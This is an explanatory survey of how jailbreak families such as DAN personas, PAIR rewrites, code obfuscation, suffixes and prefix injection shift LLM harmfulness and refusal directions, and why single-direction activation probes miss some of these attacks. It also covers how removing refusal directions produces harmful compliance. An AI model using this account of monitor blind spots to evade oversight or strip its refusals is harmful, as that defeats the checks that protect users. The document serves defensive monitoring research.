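# Jailbreaks with different internal mechanisms and the limits of single-direction probes as monitors

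## How models refuse harmful requests and what a jailbreak changes

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. To make one into a chat assistant, developers train it further to follow instructions but refuse requests that would help someone cause harm. This training is imperfect, and researchers and ordinary users have found many jailbreaks, which are changes to a prompt that get the model to give a harmful answer it would otherwise refuse to give.

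Developers therefore look for ways to detect a harmful exchange even when the model does not refuse it. One way is to use a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it runs) instead of its text. The simplest kind, a single-direction probe, produces one score for how far the activations point along a direction that tracks harm or refusal. This takes very little compute, but it relies on all harmful requests affecting the activations in the same way. Different jailbreaks can lead a model to the same harmful answer while changing its activations in different ways.

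### Tokens, layers and activations

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The list is long: 1,536 numbers in the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, and 5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter version. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention module, whose parallel units (attention heads) bring information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately. Neither module overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it, so that for token $i$ at layer $l$

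$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}).$$

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. An activation is the residual stream's value for one token at one layer. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into a probability for every possible next token.

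An activation early in a prompt cannot reflect what comes later, because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Chat models use a template that adds a few fixed tokens to mark where the user's message ends and the answer begins. Much of the research on refusal reads activations at those tokens, because by then the model has processed the whole request but has not started its answer.

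The additive design helps explain how a concept can appear as a direction. If one component adds roughly the same vector whenever a request looks dangerous, a later component can detect this by taking an inner product with that vector. Models don't have to store concepts this way, but work on truth, sentiment, humour and other features supports the hypothesis that they often do. The projection of an activation $x$ onto a unit-length direction $\hat{r}$ is a single number, $\hat{r}^{\top}x$, so two activations that differ in every other respect can receive the same score.

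### From two sets of prompts to a direction

The standard way to find a direction is difference in means. Researchers run the model on two sets of prompts, average the activations in each set, and subtract one average from the other:

$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x_i^{(l)}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x_i^{(l)}(t)$$

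Here $t$ is a prompt, and the layer $l$ and token position $i$ stay fixed. Features that are equally common in both sets cancel out, but every systematic difference remains. If the harmful prompts are also shorter or ruder, the direction will also reflect length and rudeness. To guard against this, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, wrote a counterpart for each harmful request with the same topic, grammatical form and requested output but no harmful goal.

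Studies also differ in which prompts they contrast. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) contrasts prompts that the model refused with prompts that it did not, rather than harmful prompts with harmless ones. Both resulting vectors are called the "refusal direction", but they may differ, so a finding about one may not hold for the other.

### The single refusal direction

The idea that one direction governs refusal comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference in mean activations between 128 harmful instructions, drawn from four safety benchmarks, and 128 ordinary ones. They did this at every layer and template token, which gave one candidate vector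 for each combination. They then used 32 further prompts of each kind to choose one vector. Removing it had to stop refusals, adding it had to cause them, and the model's behaviour had to change as little as possible otherwise.

Removing the direction meant subtracting from every activation its component along $\hat{r}$, at all layers and tokens. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful test instructions, but this intervention sharply reduced their refusal rates and led them to produce unsafe answers. Adding the vector at one layer made the models refuse harmless instructions from a set of 100. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because, it said, yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction barely changed most models' scores on tests of knowledge, science questions and arithmetic, but it consistently lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of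 common misconceptions.

This is strong causal evidence that the direction controls refusal, and the result held across all 13 models. However, it does not establish several things that a monitor needs.

The experiment does not settle what the direction represents. The harmful requests in the training prompts were also the ones that models refuse, so comparing them with harmless requests cannot separate a judgement of harm from a decision to refuse. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the vector might represent "harm" or "danger", or have no simple meaning. The experiment also does not show that this is the only such direction. They describe their work as an existence proof and their extraction method as probably not optimal. Removing the direction also works less well in some settings. With it removed, Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of requests from the HarmBench benchmark without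 its default system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), but to only 22.6% with that prompt.

The selection procedure also favoured a direction that was good for steering the model, which is not necessarily good for monitoring it. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports such a difference in Qwen2.5-1.5B, under an attack in which the attacker supplies the opening of the model's answer. A monitor based on the model's representation of harm caught every attacked harmful prompt and flagged no harmless ones. Adding the harm direction to the activations worked much less well. The best settings restored refusal on 71–83% of the harmful prompts but also made the model refuse 40–50% of the benign ones. Although this result comes from one small model and one attack, it shows that how well a signal works for monitoring is weak evidence of how well it works for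 steering, and vice versa.

Arditi and colleagues took a first look at how a jailbreak affects their refusal direction by appending one adversarial suffix to 128 harmful instructions given to Qwen 1.8B. The activations' alignment with the direction fell to about the level of harmless instructions, while random suffixes of the same length left it high. The attention heads that normally contributed most to the direction had shifted their attention from the harmful request to the suffix. A monitor reading that direction at that point would have given the jailbroken prompts scores close to those of harmless instructions. The analysis covers a single suffix in a single small model, so it is unclear how far the result generalises.

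### More than one direction

Researchers later separated a harmfulness direction, which tracks whether the model represents a request as harmful, from the refusal direction, and found that one can change without the other. Other researchers asked whether refusal itself has only one direction.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, replaced averaging with a search. They used gradient descent to look for vectors that do what a refusal direction should do: adding more of the vector makes refusal more likely, and removing it makes the model answer harmful prompts while leaving harmless ones alone. They then extended the search from single vectors to whole regions. A refusal cone of dimension $N$ is the set

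$$\left\{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\right\}\setminus\{0\},$$

where the $b_i$ are vectors at right angles to one another and every vector in the set has the required effects. The coefficients cannot be negative because a negative one would push against refusal. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families they found cones of up to five dimensions. The weakest directions within a cone became less effective as the number of dimensions grew, more quickly in small models than in large ones.

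Several orthogonal directions could still reflect a single mechanism, and Wollschläger and colleagues found that orthogonality is a poor guide to independence. When they removed one of two orthogonal refusal directions, the other grew weaker in later layers, because the layers in between are not linear. They therefore counted two directions as independent only if removing either one left the activations' alignment with the other unchanged at every layer. Several refusal directions met this test. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together steadily raised the attack success rate (the share of attempts that obtain a harmful answer). Removing four or more raised it above the rate from removing the difference-in-means direction alone. The search used the same target answers throughout, so it may have missed mechanisms that differ more from one another.

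In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for why a single direction worked so well. They extracted directions for 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance, from hate speech to questions too vague to answer. The directions were clearly different, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. Yet adding any of them had almost the same effect on how often the model refused. In Gemma-2-9B, strong steering along each of the 11 made the model refuse 92–100% of the prompts it should refuse and 93–100% of those it should answer. The style of the refusal changed with the direction. Joad and colleagues attribute these results to a core of internal features that many kinds of refusal share, plus others specific to each kind.

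The two sets of findings are compatible, since one vector can be enough to switch refusal on or off even though refusal has a more complex structure. That structure matters more for monitoring than the single vector's effect, because a probe that measures one direction does not detect changes orthogonal to it.

### The main families of attack

An attack family is a group of jailbreaks that use the same technique. Six families recur in the research on probes:

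- Persona framing asks the model to play a character, or places the request in a fictional scene, so that answering seems part of the role.
- Semantic rewriting keeps the harmful goal but changes how the prompt expresses it, for instance with a persuasive pretext or a different tense.
- Code obfuscation presents the request as a programming task.
- Optimised suffixes are strings, usually meaningless to a human reader, that a search algorithm finds and the attacker appends to the request.
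- Prefix injection steers the model into opening its answer with words of agreement, after which a refusal would be an unlikely continuation.
- Many-shot prompts place a long series of examples of compliance before the real request.

These labels describe the text of an attack, not its effect on the model. Studies also draw the boundaries differently. *JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) sorts attacks by how the attacker produces the prompt, so it classes PAIR, in which one model revises prompts using feedback from another, as a multi-agent attack. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats PAIR as semantic rewriting. Real attacks also mix techniques. Chowdhury and colleagues split roleplay prompts into a persona, a scenario and closing instructions, and found that a part with little effect on its own could matter a good deal when the others were present. How to interpret a probe's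 failure on a "new" family therefore depends largely on how the study defined its families.

### What a different internal route can mean

Models can give the same harmful answer because of different internal failures. Kabir and Tiganj (2026) showed this in *Behind Harmful Compliance* for attacks that alter a model's weights. They made copies of two models comply with harmful requests by fine-tuning on harmful answers, by reinforcement learning, and by editing out a refusal direction. All the copies scored near the maximum for harmfulness. When asked, the copies trained by reinforcement learning still judged the requests to be policy violations, whereas the fine-tuned ones had largely lost that judgement. Jailbreaks change only the prompt, but they may also work through different internal failures. An attack's route is the pattern of internal changes by which it leads the model to a harmful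 answer, and researchers use at least three kinds of evidence to argue that two attacks take different routes.

One way to study what a jailbreak changes is to measure how it shifts a model's activations along the harmfulness and refusal directions. Researchers project the activations onto these directions with and without the attack and compare the results. In Llama-3.1-8B, Chua and colleagues found that a persona attack lowered the refusal signal and left the harmfulness signal high, while a rewriting attack did roughly the reverse. This method covers only the directions researchers choose to measure.

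In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 attack methods and trained probes to predict which attempts would succeed. The probes did well on attack methods from their training data, but their accuracy was often below chance on methods left out of it. The researchers conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt. Their probes predict whether an attack will work, which is a different task from detecting a harmful request.

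The third kind concerns causal components, the parts of the network that make an attack succeed or fail when researchers alter them. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) identified attention heads that several attacks suppress. Suppressing eight of these heads directly, with no attack in the prompt, raised the rate of harmful answers in Llama-3-8B from about zero to 95%, while suppressing 21 random heads raised it to 4%. *ASGuard* (Park, Park and Kang, 2025) studied an attack that rephrases requests in the past tense, and traced it to a small set of heads in each of four models. Switching those heads off lowered the attack's success rate by 4 to 13 percentage points. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied an attack that exploits a model's tendency to continue a text, and found some heads that support refusal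 and others that work against it.

Differences between such lists of heads are not reliable evidence that each attack has its own mechanism, even within one model. In Llama-2-7B, Yin and colleagues found most of the suppressed heads in the earliest layers, while Deng and colleagues found their influential heads mainly in layers 15–17 and 25–27. But Yin and colleagues' search stopped at layer 14, so it could not have found the later heads. They also state that suppressing the heads they identified is enough to bypass refusal, but is not necessarily the only way real attacks do it.

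Two attacks can look alike on one kind of evidence and different on another. Many attention heads write to the refusal direction, so two attacks can disable different heads and still produce the same drop in the projection onto that direction. Two attacks can also act on the same heads with different strength and land in different places on a plot of harmfulness against refusal. A probe that learned the wording of familiar attacks can fail on an unfamiliar one, even if the model processes them all in the same way. He et al. report that, across seven attacks and five models, jailbreaks consistently strengthen components that favour agreement and weaken those that favour refusal. That result is compatible with the separate movements that Chua et al. measured.

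These differences matter to a single-direction probe mainly through their effect on the request's projection onto that direction. The probe can still detect two attacks that work through entirely different attention heads if both leave the harmful request with a high projection. It fails when an attack lowers the projection and still gets the model to answer, whatever mechanism caused the drop.

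## How a single-direction probe raises an alarm

A single-direction probe does one small calculation each time it runs. It takes the activation $h$ at a fixed layer and token and computes

$$s(h) = w^{\top}h + b.$$

The vector $w$ points along the chosen direction, and the number $b$ shifts every score by the same amount. The monitor raises an alarm when the score $s(h)$ reaches a threshold $\tau$. Developers make the harder decisions beforehand: where in the model to read, what their labels mean, how to fit $w$ and $b$, and how many false alarms to accept.

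### Choosing a layer and a token

Developers usually choose the layer by fitting a probe at each candidate layer and keeping the probe that best classifies examples outside its training data. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) chose layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B this way in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. They trained their probes to detect conversations that could lead to significant harm, a broader target than harmful requests.

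The choice of token affects what the score measures. The two usual choices are the last token of the user's instruction and the last template token, which comes just before the answer. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, argue that these positions carry different information. They looked at harmful instructions that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. Activations at the last instruction token grouped mainly by whether the instruction was harmful, while those at the last template token grouped by whether the model would refuse.

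In a long conversation, a single token may carry too little information. McKenzie and colleagues found that probes that used only the last token consistently did poorly, while the best ones combined information from all the tokens. Simply averaging the tokens' scores still uses a single direction, because the result equals the score of their average activation.

### Four labels for one prompt

The next step is to collect prompts and label them. Research on jailbreaks uses four easily confused labels: the request is harmful, the model will refuse, the jailbreak will succeed, and the output is harmful. Suppose a user asks a model to play a con artist in a novel and write the exact text message that would get a pensioner to reveal his bank password. The request is harmful because the message would work just as well outside the novel. The other three labels depend on how the model responds.

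| The model's answer | Request harmful | Model refuses | Jailbreak succeeds | Output harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines to help | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Writes a scene with no usable message | Yes | No | No | No |
| Writes a convincing message | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Writes no message, but a tirade of abuse about old people | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Chat models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same prompt can lead to different outcomes on different attempts. A probe that reads only the prompt gives the same score every time, so at best it can estimate how likely each outcome is.

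The outcome also depends on the model. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, collected 20 answers to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts from each of 150 small models and measured how often each prompt avoided a refusal. The average correlation of these rates across prompts was 0.984 between two models that shared a pretraining run and differed only in the order of their later training examples, and 0.811 between two models from separate pretraining runs on the same data. Labels for refusal or success that developers collect on one model are therefore partly wrong for another, unlike labels for whether a request is harmful, which don't depend on the model.

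Researchers can label the same answer differently depending on the measure they use. Arditi and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry", and used a separate model to judge whether the answer was safe. Kirch and colleagues used a grader that counts a jailbreak as successful if the answer fulfils the harmful request, even with caveats, but not if the answer is vague. An answer that apologised and then supplied the con artist's message would count as a refusal under the phrase check and a successful jailbreak under the grader.

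A probe trained on one of these labels can measure another poorly. Kirch and colleagues trained their probes of jailbreak success only on harmful prompts. Such a probe should give a low score to a harmful request that the model reliably refuses.

In the four small models tested in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, probes on the prompt's activations separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, but predictions of whether the model would comply under attack were no better than chance. The attacker supplies the opening words of the model's response, which come after the prompt and so cannot change the activations the probe reads.

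Harm and refusal usually go together, so a probe can score well on harm labels while mostly tracking refusal. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, express a monitor's score for prompt $x$ as a mixture:

$$s(x) = \alpha J(x) + \beta P(x) + \varepsilon,$$

where $J$ is the model's judgement of the request, $P$ is its tendency to refuse, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. If $\beta$ is large, the monitor is unreliable as a check on the model, since a jailbreak that lowers the tendency to refuse also lowers the score.

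To see whether the score mainly reflected the request or the model's decision to refuse, Mishra and colleagues compared pairs of models on prompts that one refused and the other answered. A score that reflects only the request should not depend on which model refused. Across 15 models, scores from the last instruction token were largely independent of the decision, while scores from the last template token followed it. At the same false-alarm rate, the template-token scores caught 44% of harmful prompts, more than the 32% that the models refused. Part of that gain came from refusals missed by the phrase matching used to identify them.

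If a probe is applied to the answer as well as the request, the correct label can change during the exchange. In its training data, *Deep Research Agents Brings Deeper Harm* (2025) labels a harmful question as harmful when it stands alone or is followed by a helpful answer, but as harmless when it is followed by a refusal. A probe trained on those labels measures the harm in the exchange so far, not just in the request.

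### Fitting the direction

With labelled activations in hand, developers need a $w$. Difference in means sets $w = \mu_{1} - \mu_{0}$, the harmful average minus the harmless one. Logistic regression searches for $w$ instead. It converts each score into a probability, $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, and adjusts $w$ and $b$ to minimise

$$-\sum_{j}\big[\,y_j \log p_j + (1-y_j)\log(1-p_j)\,\big],$$

where $y_j$ is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one. This penalises confident mistakes most heavily.

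Difference in means and logistic regression can give different directions. Suppose activations have only two coordinates. Harm moves an activation from $(0,0)$ to $(2,0)$, and the length of the request moves it along the diagonal $(1,1)$. If length varies equally in both classes, it cancels out when the averages are subtracted, and difference in means gives the direction $(1,0)$. But length still affects individual scores, so a long harmless request at $(2,2)$ and a short harmful one at $(2,0)$ both score 2. Logistic regression can correct for this by tilting its direction $w$ towards $(1,-1)$. At $(1,-1)$, the long harmless request scores 0 and the short harmful one still scores 2.

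*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) treats that tilt as a weakness when the goal is to find the direction that represents a concept. The tilt helps a monitor as long as new traffic resembles the training data, but it also makes the score depend on the second coordinate. If an attack moves the harmful request from $(2,0)$ to $(2,2)$ for a reason unrelated to length, the tilted probe's score falls from 2 to 0, while the difference-in-means score stays the same.

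Marks and Tegmark also give a formula that produces the tilt without a search, $w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_0)$, where $\Sigma$ describes how activations vary within each class. They intend it for data from the same distribution as the training set. In their experiments on true and false statements, difference in means classified about as accurately as logistic regression, including on new kinds of statement, and the directions it found had more causal effect on the model's output. These results are about truth, so they are only indirect evidence about harm.

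Difference in means picks up every systematic difference between the two sets of prompts, including irrelevant ones. Logistic regression can give an unhelpful feature less weight, but it will also rely on an accidental one that separates the training prompts well. It is also more sensitive to small training sets, because an activation has thousands of coordinates and many different directions will usually separate a few hundred prompts perfectly. Developers therefore add a penalty on large weights, whose strength helps determine which direction they get.

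### Setting the threshold and measuring errors

Developers set the threshold by running the probe on harmless traffic. To flag 1% of it, they place $\tau$ at the 99th percentile of the harmless scores. They need harmful examples only to measure how much the monitor catches at that threshold. Two rates describe the result:

$$\text{detection rate} = \Pr(s \ge \tau \mid \text{harmful}), \qquad \text{false positive rate} = \Pr(s \ge \tau \mid \text{harmless}).$$

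Both rates depend on what counts as one input. If each message had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a harmless conversation of 50 messages would have about a 40% chance of at least one. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) therefore set thresholds by conversation in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, allowing their probe to flag at most 5% of the harmless conversations used for calibration. The probe is more complex than a single direction, but it also compares a score with a threshold. On test data, it flagged 5.44% of harmless conversations and detected 93.1% of harmful passages. The false-alarm rate stayed close to 5% because the test and calibration data were similar. A threshold may not give the same rate on a different kind of prompt.

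Many papers summarise a probe's performance with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a random harmful input scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. It also equals the average detection rate across all false positive rates. A monitor that must flag no more than 1% of harmless traffic uses only the lowest hundredth of that range. A probe that detected nothing below a 1% false positive rate and everything above it would have an AUROC of 0.99.

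This problem also occurs in real monitors, in milder forms. McKenzie and colleagues' probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91 on their test sets, but the best one detected only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a 1% false positive rate. *TERMon* (2026), a paper on monitors for AI on small devices, reports a more extreme case in which a signal had an AUROC of 0.836 for recognising unfamiliar images but detected only 2.8% of them at a 1% false positive rate.

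AUROC can also rank monitors in the wrong order for a deployment. On a set of isolated cybersecurity requests, Alfano and colleagues' probe had a higher AUROC than three language models that classified the text. But all three models did better than the probe when the comparison covered only false positive rates below 10%.

AUROC also does not depend on where the scores lie relative to the threshold. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* compares two harm probes on prompts that sound alarming, some harmful and some harmless. Their AUROCs were 0.79 and 0.78, but the first flagged 12% of the harmless prompts and the second flagged 64%. The second probe was trained on a wider mix of harmful prompts, and its average scores were 0.40 higher for both harmful and harmless prompts. Adding the same amount to every score does not change the ranking, so it does not change AUROC.

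### When harmful conversations are rare

The share of alarms that are correct, called precision, also depends on how common harm is. If $\pi$ is the share of conversations that are harmful, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{detection rate}}{\pi \cdot \text{detection rate} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{false positive rate}}.$$

Suppose 1 conversation in 10,000 is harmful and a monitor detects 90% of harmful conversations. Out of a million conversations, 100 are harmful and the monitor catches 90 of them. With a 1% false positive rate, it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so about 0.9% of its alarms are correct. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% leaves about 1,000 false alarms, and about 8% of alarms are then correct. Even with a 0.01% false positive rate, slightly more than half the alarms would be false.

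Test sets often hide this because they contain so many attacks. On a test set that is half harmful, the monitor with a 1% false positive rate would have a precision of about 99%. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined 11 evaluations of systems that detect when an attacker has taken over an AI agent, and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. At an assumed attack rate of 2%, a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 had a precision of 0.076, or about 12 false alarms for each correct one. Changing only how many of the harmless examples resembled attacks moved its precision between 0.039 and 0.117.

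Very low false positive rates are also hard to verify. One of the language models that Alfano and colleagues tested flagged none of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, but the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its false positive rate was still 0.12%. If that were the true rate, and a monitor detected 90% of harmful conversations when 1 in 10,000 conversations was harmful, only about 7% of its alarms would be correct.

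The effect of low precision depends on what an alarm triggers. If an alarm blocks the conversation, the monitor with a 1% false positive rate blocks about 111 harmless conversations for every harmful one. McKenzie and colleagues concluded that their probes could not work alone where false positives directly affect users. If an alarm only sends the conversation for a closer check, the same monitor sends about 10,000 out of a million, including 90 of the 100 harmful ones. Alfano and colleagues describe a milder response, in which the system steers the model towards a safe answer when the request raises an alarm. If the model then refuses or offers harmless help, the score should fall and the system can let the answer through.

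### Movement at right angles to the probe

A better threshold cannot recover information that the score leaves out. Suppose an attack moves an activation from $h$ to $h+v$. The score changes by

$$w^{\top}v = \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $v$. When they are at right angles, $\cos\theta$ is zero and the score stays the same, however large the movement.

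A probe with $w=(1,0)$, $b=0$ and a threshold of 2 raises an alarm for a harmful request at $(3,0)$, which scores 3. An attack that moves the activation to $(3,4)$ changes it a lot, but the score is still 3 and the alarm still goes off. An attack that moves it to $(1,4)$ lowers the score to 1, so no alarm goes off. The second coordinate might distinguish this prompt from a harmless one at $(1,0)$, but the probe gives both the same score. In a model with 5,120 numbers per activation, an activation can move in 5,119 independent directions without changing the score.

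Fitting $w$ differently changes which movements the probe misses, but it always misses some. EleutherAI, a research group, proved in a blog post that any linear predictor that does better than a constant guess must have a positive inner product with the difference in means. The rest of its direction can be anything. If the difference in means is $(1,0)$, then $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ both qualify, although they are at right angles, so movement along one leaves the other's score unchanged. Requiring higher accuracy narrows the choice of directions, but two probes that do equally well on the training data can still miss different attacks.

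Marks and Tegmark found a real case of this geometry in the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. True and false statements about which country a city is in separated along one axis. The same statements with "not" added separated along a second axis, roughly perpendicular to the first. A probe that read only the first axis would give true and false negated statements similar scores, even though the model's activations differ between them.

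## How attacks move the harmfulness and refusal signals

Most measurements of how jailbreaks change a request's activations use two directions, harmfulness and refusal. Some attacks lower the activations' projection onto only one of these directions, so a probe that reads the other still works. Other attacks lower both projections or neither.

### Separating harmfulness from refusal

Most of the evidence that harmfulness and refusal are separate signals comes from Zhao and colleagues. In their clustering test, activations at the last instruction token grouped by whether the request was harmful, while those at the last template token grouped by whether the model refused. They chose these positions after noticing that models refused far fewer harmful requests when the template tokens after the instruction were missing, which suggested that refusal forms at those tokens.

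The clustering could also arise if both positions tracked harm and the model misjudged some requests by the time it reached the last template token. An accepted harmful request would then cluster with harmless ones because the model had come to represent it as harmless. To rule this out, Zhao and colleagues needed a test in which the two directions have different effects.

Ordinary steering does not distinguish the harmfulness signal from the refusal signal. The harmfulness direction came from the last instruction token and the refusal direction from the last template token. Adding either one to a harmless request made the model refuse, even though the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2.

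They therefore designed a "reply inversion" task. After each request they added a question asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A judgement of harm now calls for a word of agreement. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the results with two requests:

| Request | No steering | Steering with the harmfulness direction | Adding the refusal direction |
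|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No |

The harmfulness direction changes the answer both ways, as it should if it tracks harm. The refusal direction is harder to interpret. It seems to favour negative words, whatever the question. That would explain why the answer about the bomb did not stay "Certainly", as it should have if the direction left the judgement of harm alone. Zhao and colleagues took a similar view in an online exchange with a reader, describing the direction's effect as shallow. They said it mostly makes the model produce words it has learned to refuse with, which vary with the context. A refusal probe may therefore measure how close the model is to producing such words, and many jailbreaks try to stop the model from producing them.

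Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions can differ between risk categories, while refusal directions are more consistent. A single harmfulness direction averaged over all categories may therefore fit some risks better than others.

### Jailbreaks and Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues then measured both signals on jailbreak prompts that used adversarial suffixes, persuasion or prompt templates. They scored each signal by whether the activation was closer to those for harmful requests the model refused or those for harmless requests it accepted. The jailbreaks generally moved the refusal signal to the harmless side, but the harmfulness signal stayed high for only some of them.

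This led to Latent Guard, a monitor that flags a request when its activation at the last instruction token lies closer to the harmful group. At any one layer, such a rule is equivalent to a single-direction probe. If $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the harmful and harmless averages, the difference between the squared distances is

$$\lVert h-\mu_0\rVert^2-\lVert h-\mu_1\rVert^2 = 2(\mu_1-\mu_0)^{\top}h + \lVert\mu_0\rVert^2-\lVert\mu_1\rVert^2.$$

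The first term is a projection onto the difference in means, and the rest is constant. If we compare cosine similarities instead, the result is also a projection onto a fixed vector, once the activation is scaled to unit length.

Zhao and colleagues compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3 8B, a guard model, which is a separate language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. They describe Latent Guard as comparable or better across jailbreak methods. Its advantage was largest on persuasion prompts and on harmless requests that the tested model had wrongly refused. On persuasion prompts that had jailbroken Qwen2, Latent Guard was right 75% of the time and Llama Guard 3 was right 17.8% of the time.

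Those prompts are all harmful, so the two figures are detection rates, each at the monitor's own threshold. They do not show how many harmless prompts each monitor would flag, and a fair comparison would set both to the same false positive rate. The gap is still large, which suggests that persuasion can hide harm from a monitor that reads the text while leaving it detectable in the activations, although Latent Guard missed a quarter of the prompts.

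The harmfulness signal also changed little when Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions. They read the signal from the activations, whereas Kabir and Tiganj asked fine-tuned models for a verdict and found that the models largely stopped judging such requests to be violations. Both findings could be true if a model kept the internal signal but lost the ability to report it.

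### Three attacks on Llama-3.1-8B

Chua and colleagues used the same two token positions to compare attack families. They computed the harmfulness and refusal directions from 300 harmful prompts in AdvBench and 300 harmless ones in UltraChat, and projected successful jailbreak prompts onto them at layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B. The two directions are most alike around layer 12 and diverge in the late layers, so layer 27 is a good place to see them move separately.

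They chose one attack from each of three families:

- DAN, short for "do anything now", represents persona framing. These prompts kept the harmfulness projection high but lowered the refusal projection.
- PAIR represents semantic rewriting. It pushed harmfulness below zero but left refusal active.
- CodeAttack represents code obfuscation. It lowered both projections, and its prompts landed close to the harmless ones.

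Plain harmful requests scored high on both directions and harmless requests on neither.

The negative harmfulness score for PAIR means that the model represented the rewritten requests as less harmful than ordinary harmless ones. Chua and colleagues suggest this is because PAIR's rewrites resemble educational or safety-related text. The pattern also held at layers other than 27. DAN prompts activated the harmfulness direction from layer 12 to layer 28, PAIR prompts scored negative at nearly every layer, and CodeAttack prompts stayed near zero throughout. Moving a harmfulness probe to another layer would therefore not have helped much against PAIR or CodeAttack.

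The results for a second model, Qwen-2.5-7B, were less clear. CodeAttack again overlapped with harmless prompts, but DAN and PAIR had moderate to high projections on both directions. Elsewhere in the paper, Chua and colleagues state that PAIR makes the harmfulness signal negative in both models. That statement is based on average cosine similarities rather than projections, which may explain the discrepancy. Either way, the evidence that rewriting hides harm is stronger for Llama than for Qwen. Latent Guard's 75% on persuasion prompts, which are also a form of rewriting, came from a Qwen model.

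These measurements support the claim that these three attacks act differently on Llama-3.1-8B. They cover only one attack per family, so they don't show that every persona or rewriting attack will behave like DAN or PAIR. They also show where groups of prompts lie, not how many prompts a probe would catch at a given false positive rate.

Prefix injection adds a fourth pattern, in which neither prompt-side signal moves, because the attacker's words come after the prompt. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* reports that the prompts Qwen2.5-1.5B answered under attack had an average harm score of 0.975, compared with 0.966 for harmful prompts it refused without the attack and 0.055 for harmless ones. The result held in the larger, 14-billion-parameter Phi-3-medium, where the attack cut refusals from 100% to 15% and the harmful prompts that the model answered still averaged 0.96.

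A model can thus comply with nearly all harmful requests even when their harm scores are high. Under a weaker version of the attack, which succeeded on 29 of 70 harmful prompts, the harm score still partly predicted which prompts the model would refuse, with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.72. The probe was also less reliable on unfamiliar phrasing, averaging 0.97 on requests phrased like its training data but only 0.49 on unsafe prompts phrased differently.

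### An attack that succeeds with the refusal signal on

In Chua and colleagues' experiments, the rewriting attack PAIR activates the refusal direction in Llama-3.1-8B and still succeeds. This is hard to reconcile with the claim in their list of contributions that successful attacks suppress that direction while the model reads the prompt. The claim in their abstract, that attacks suppress either refusal or harmfulness, is more accurate.

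Other findings match the stronger claim. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports that similarity to the refusal direction drops markedly under adversarial prompts, and proposes removing that direction to simulate a worst-case jailbreak. Zhao and colleagues also found that jailbreaks suppressed refusal overall. If PAIR does leave the refusal signal high, a defence that simulates jailbreaks by removing the refusal direction would not cover it.

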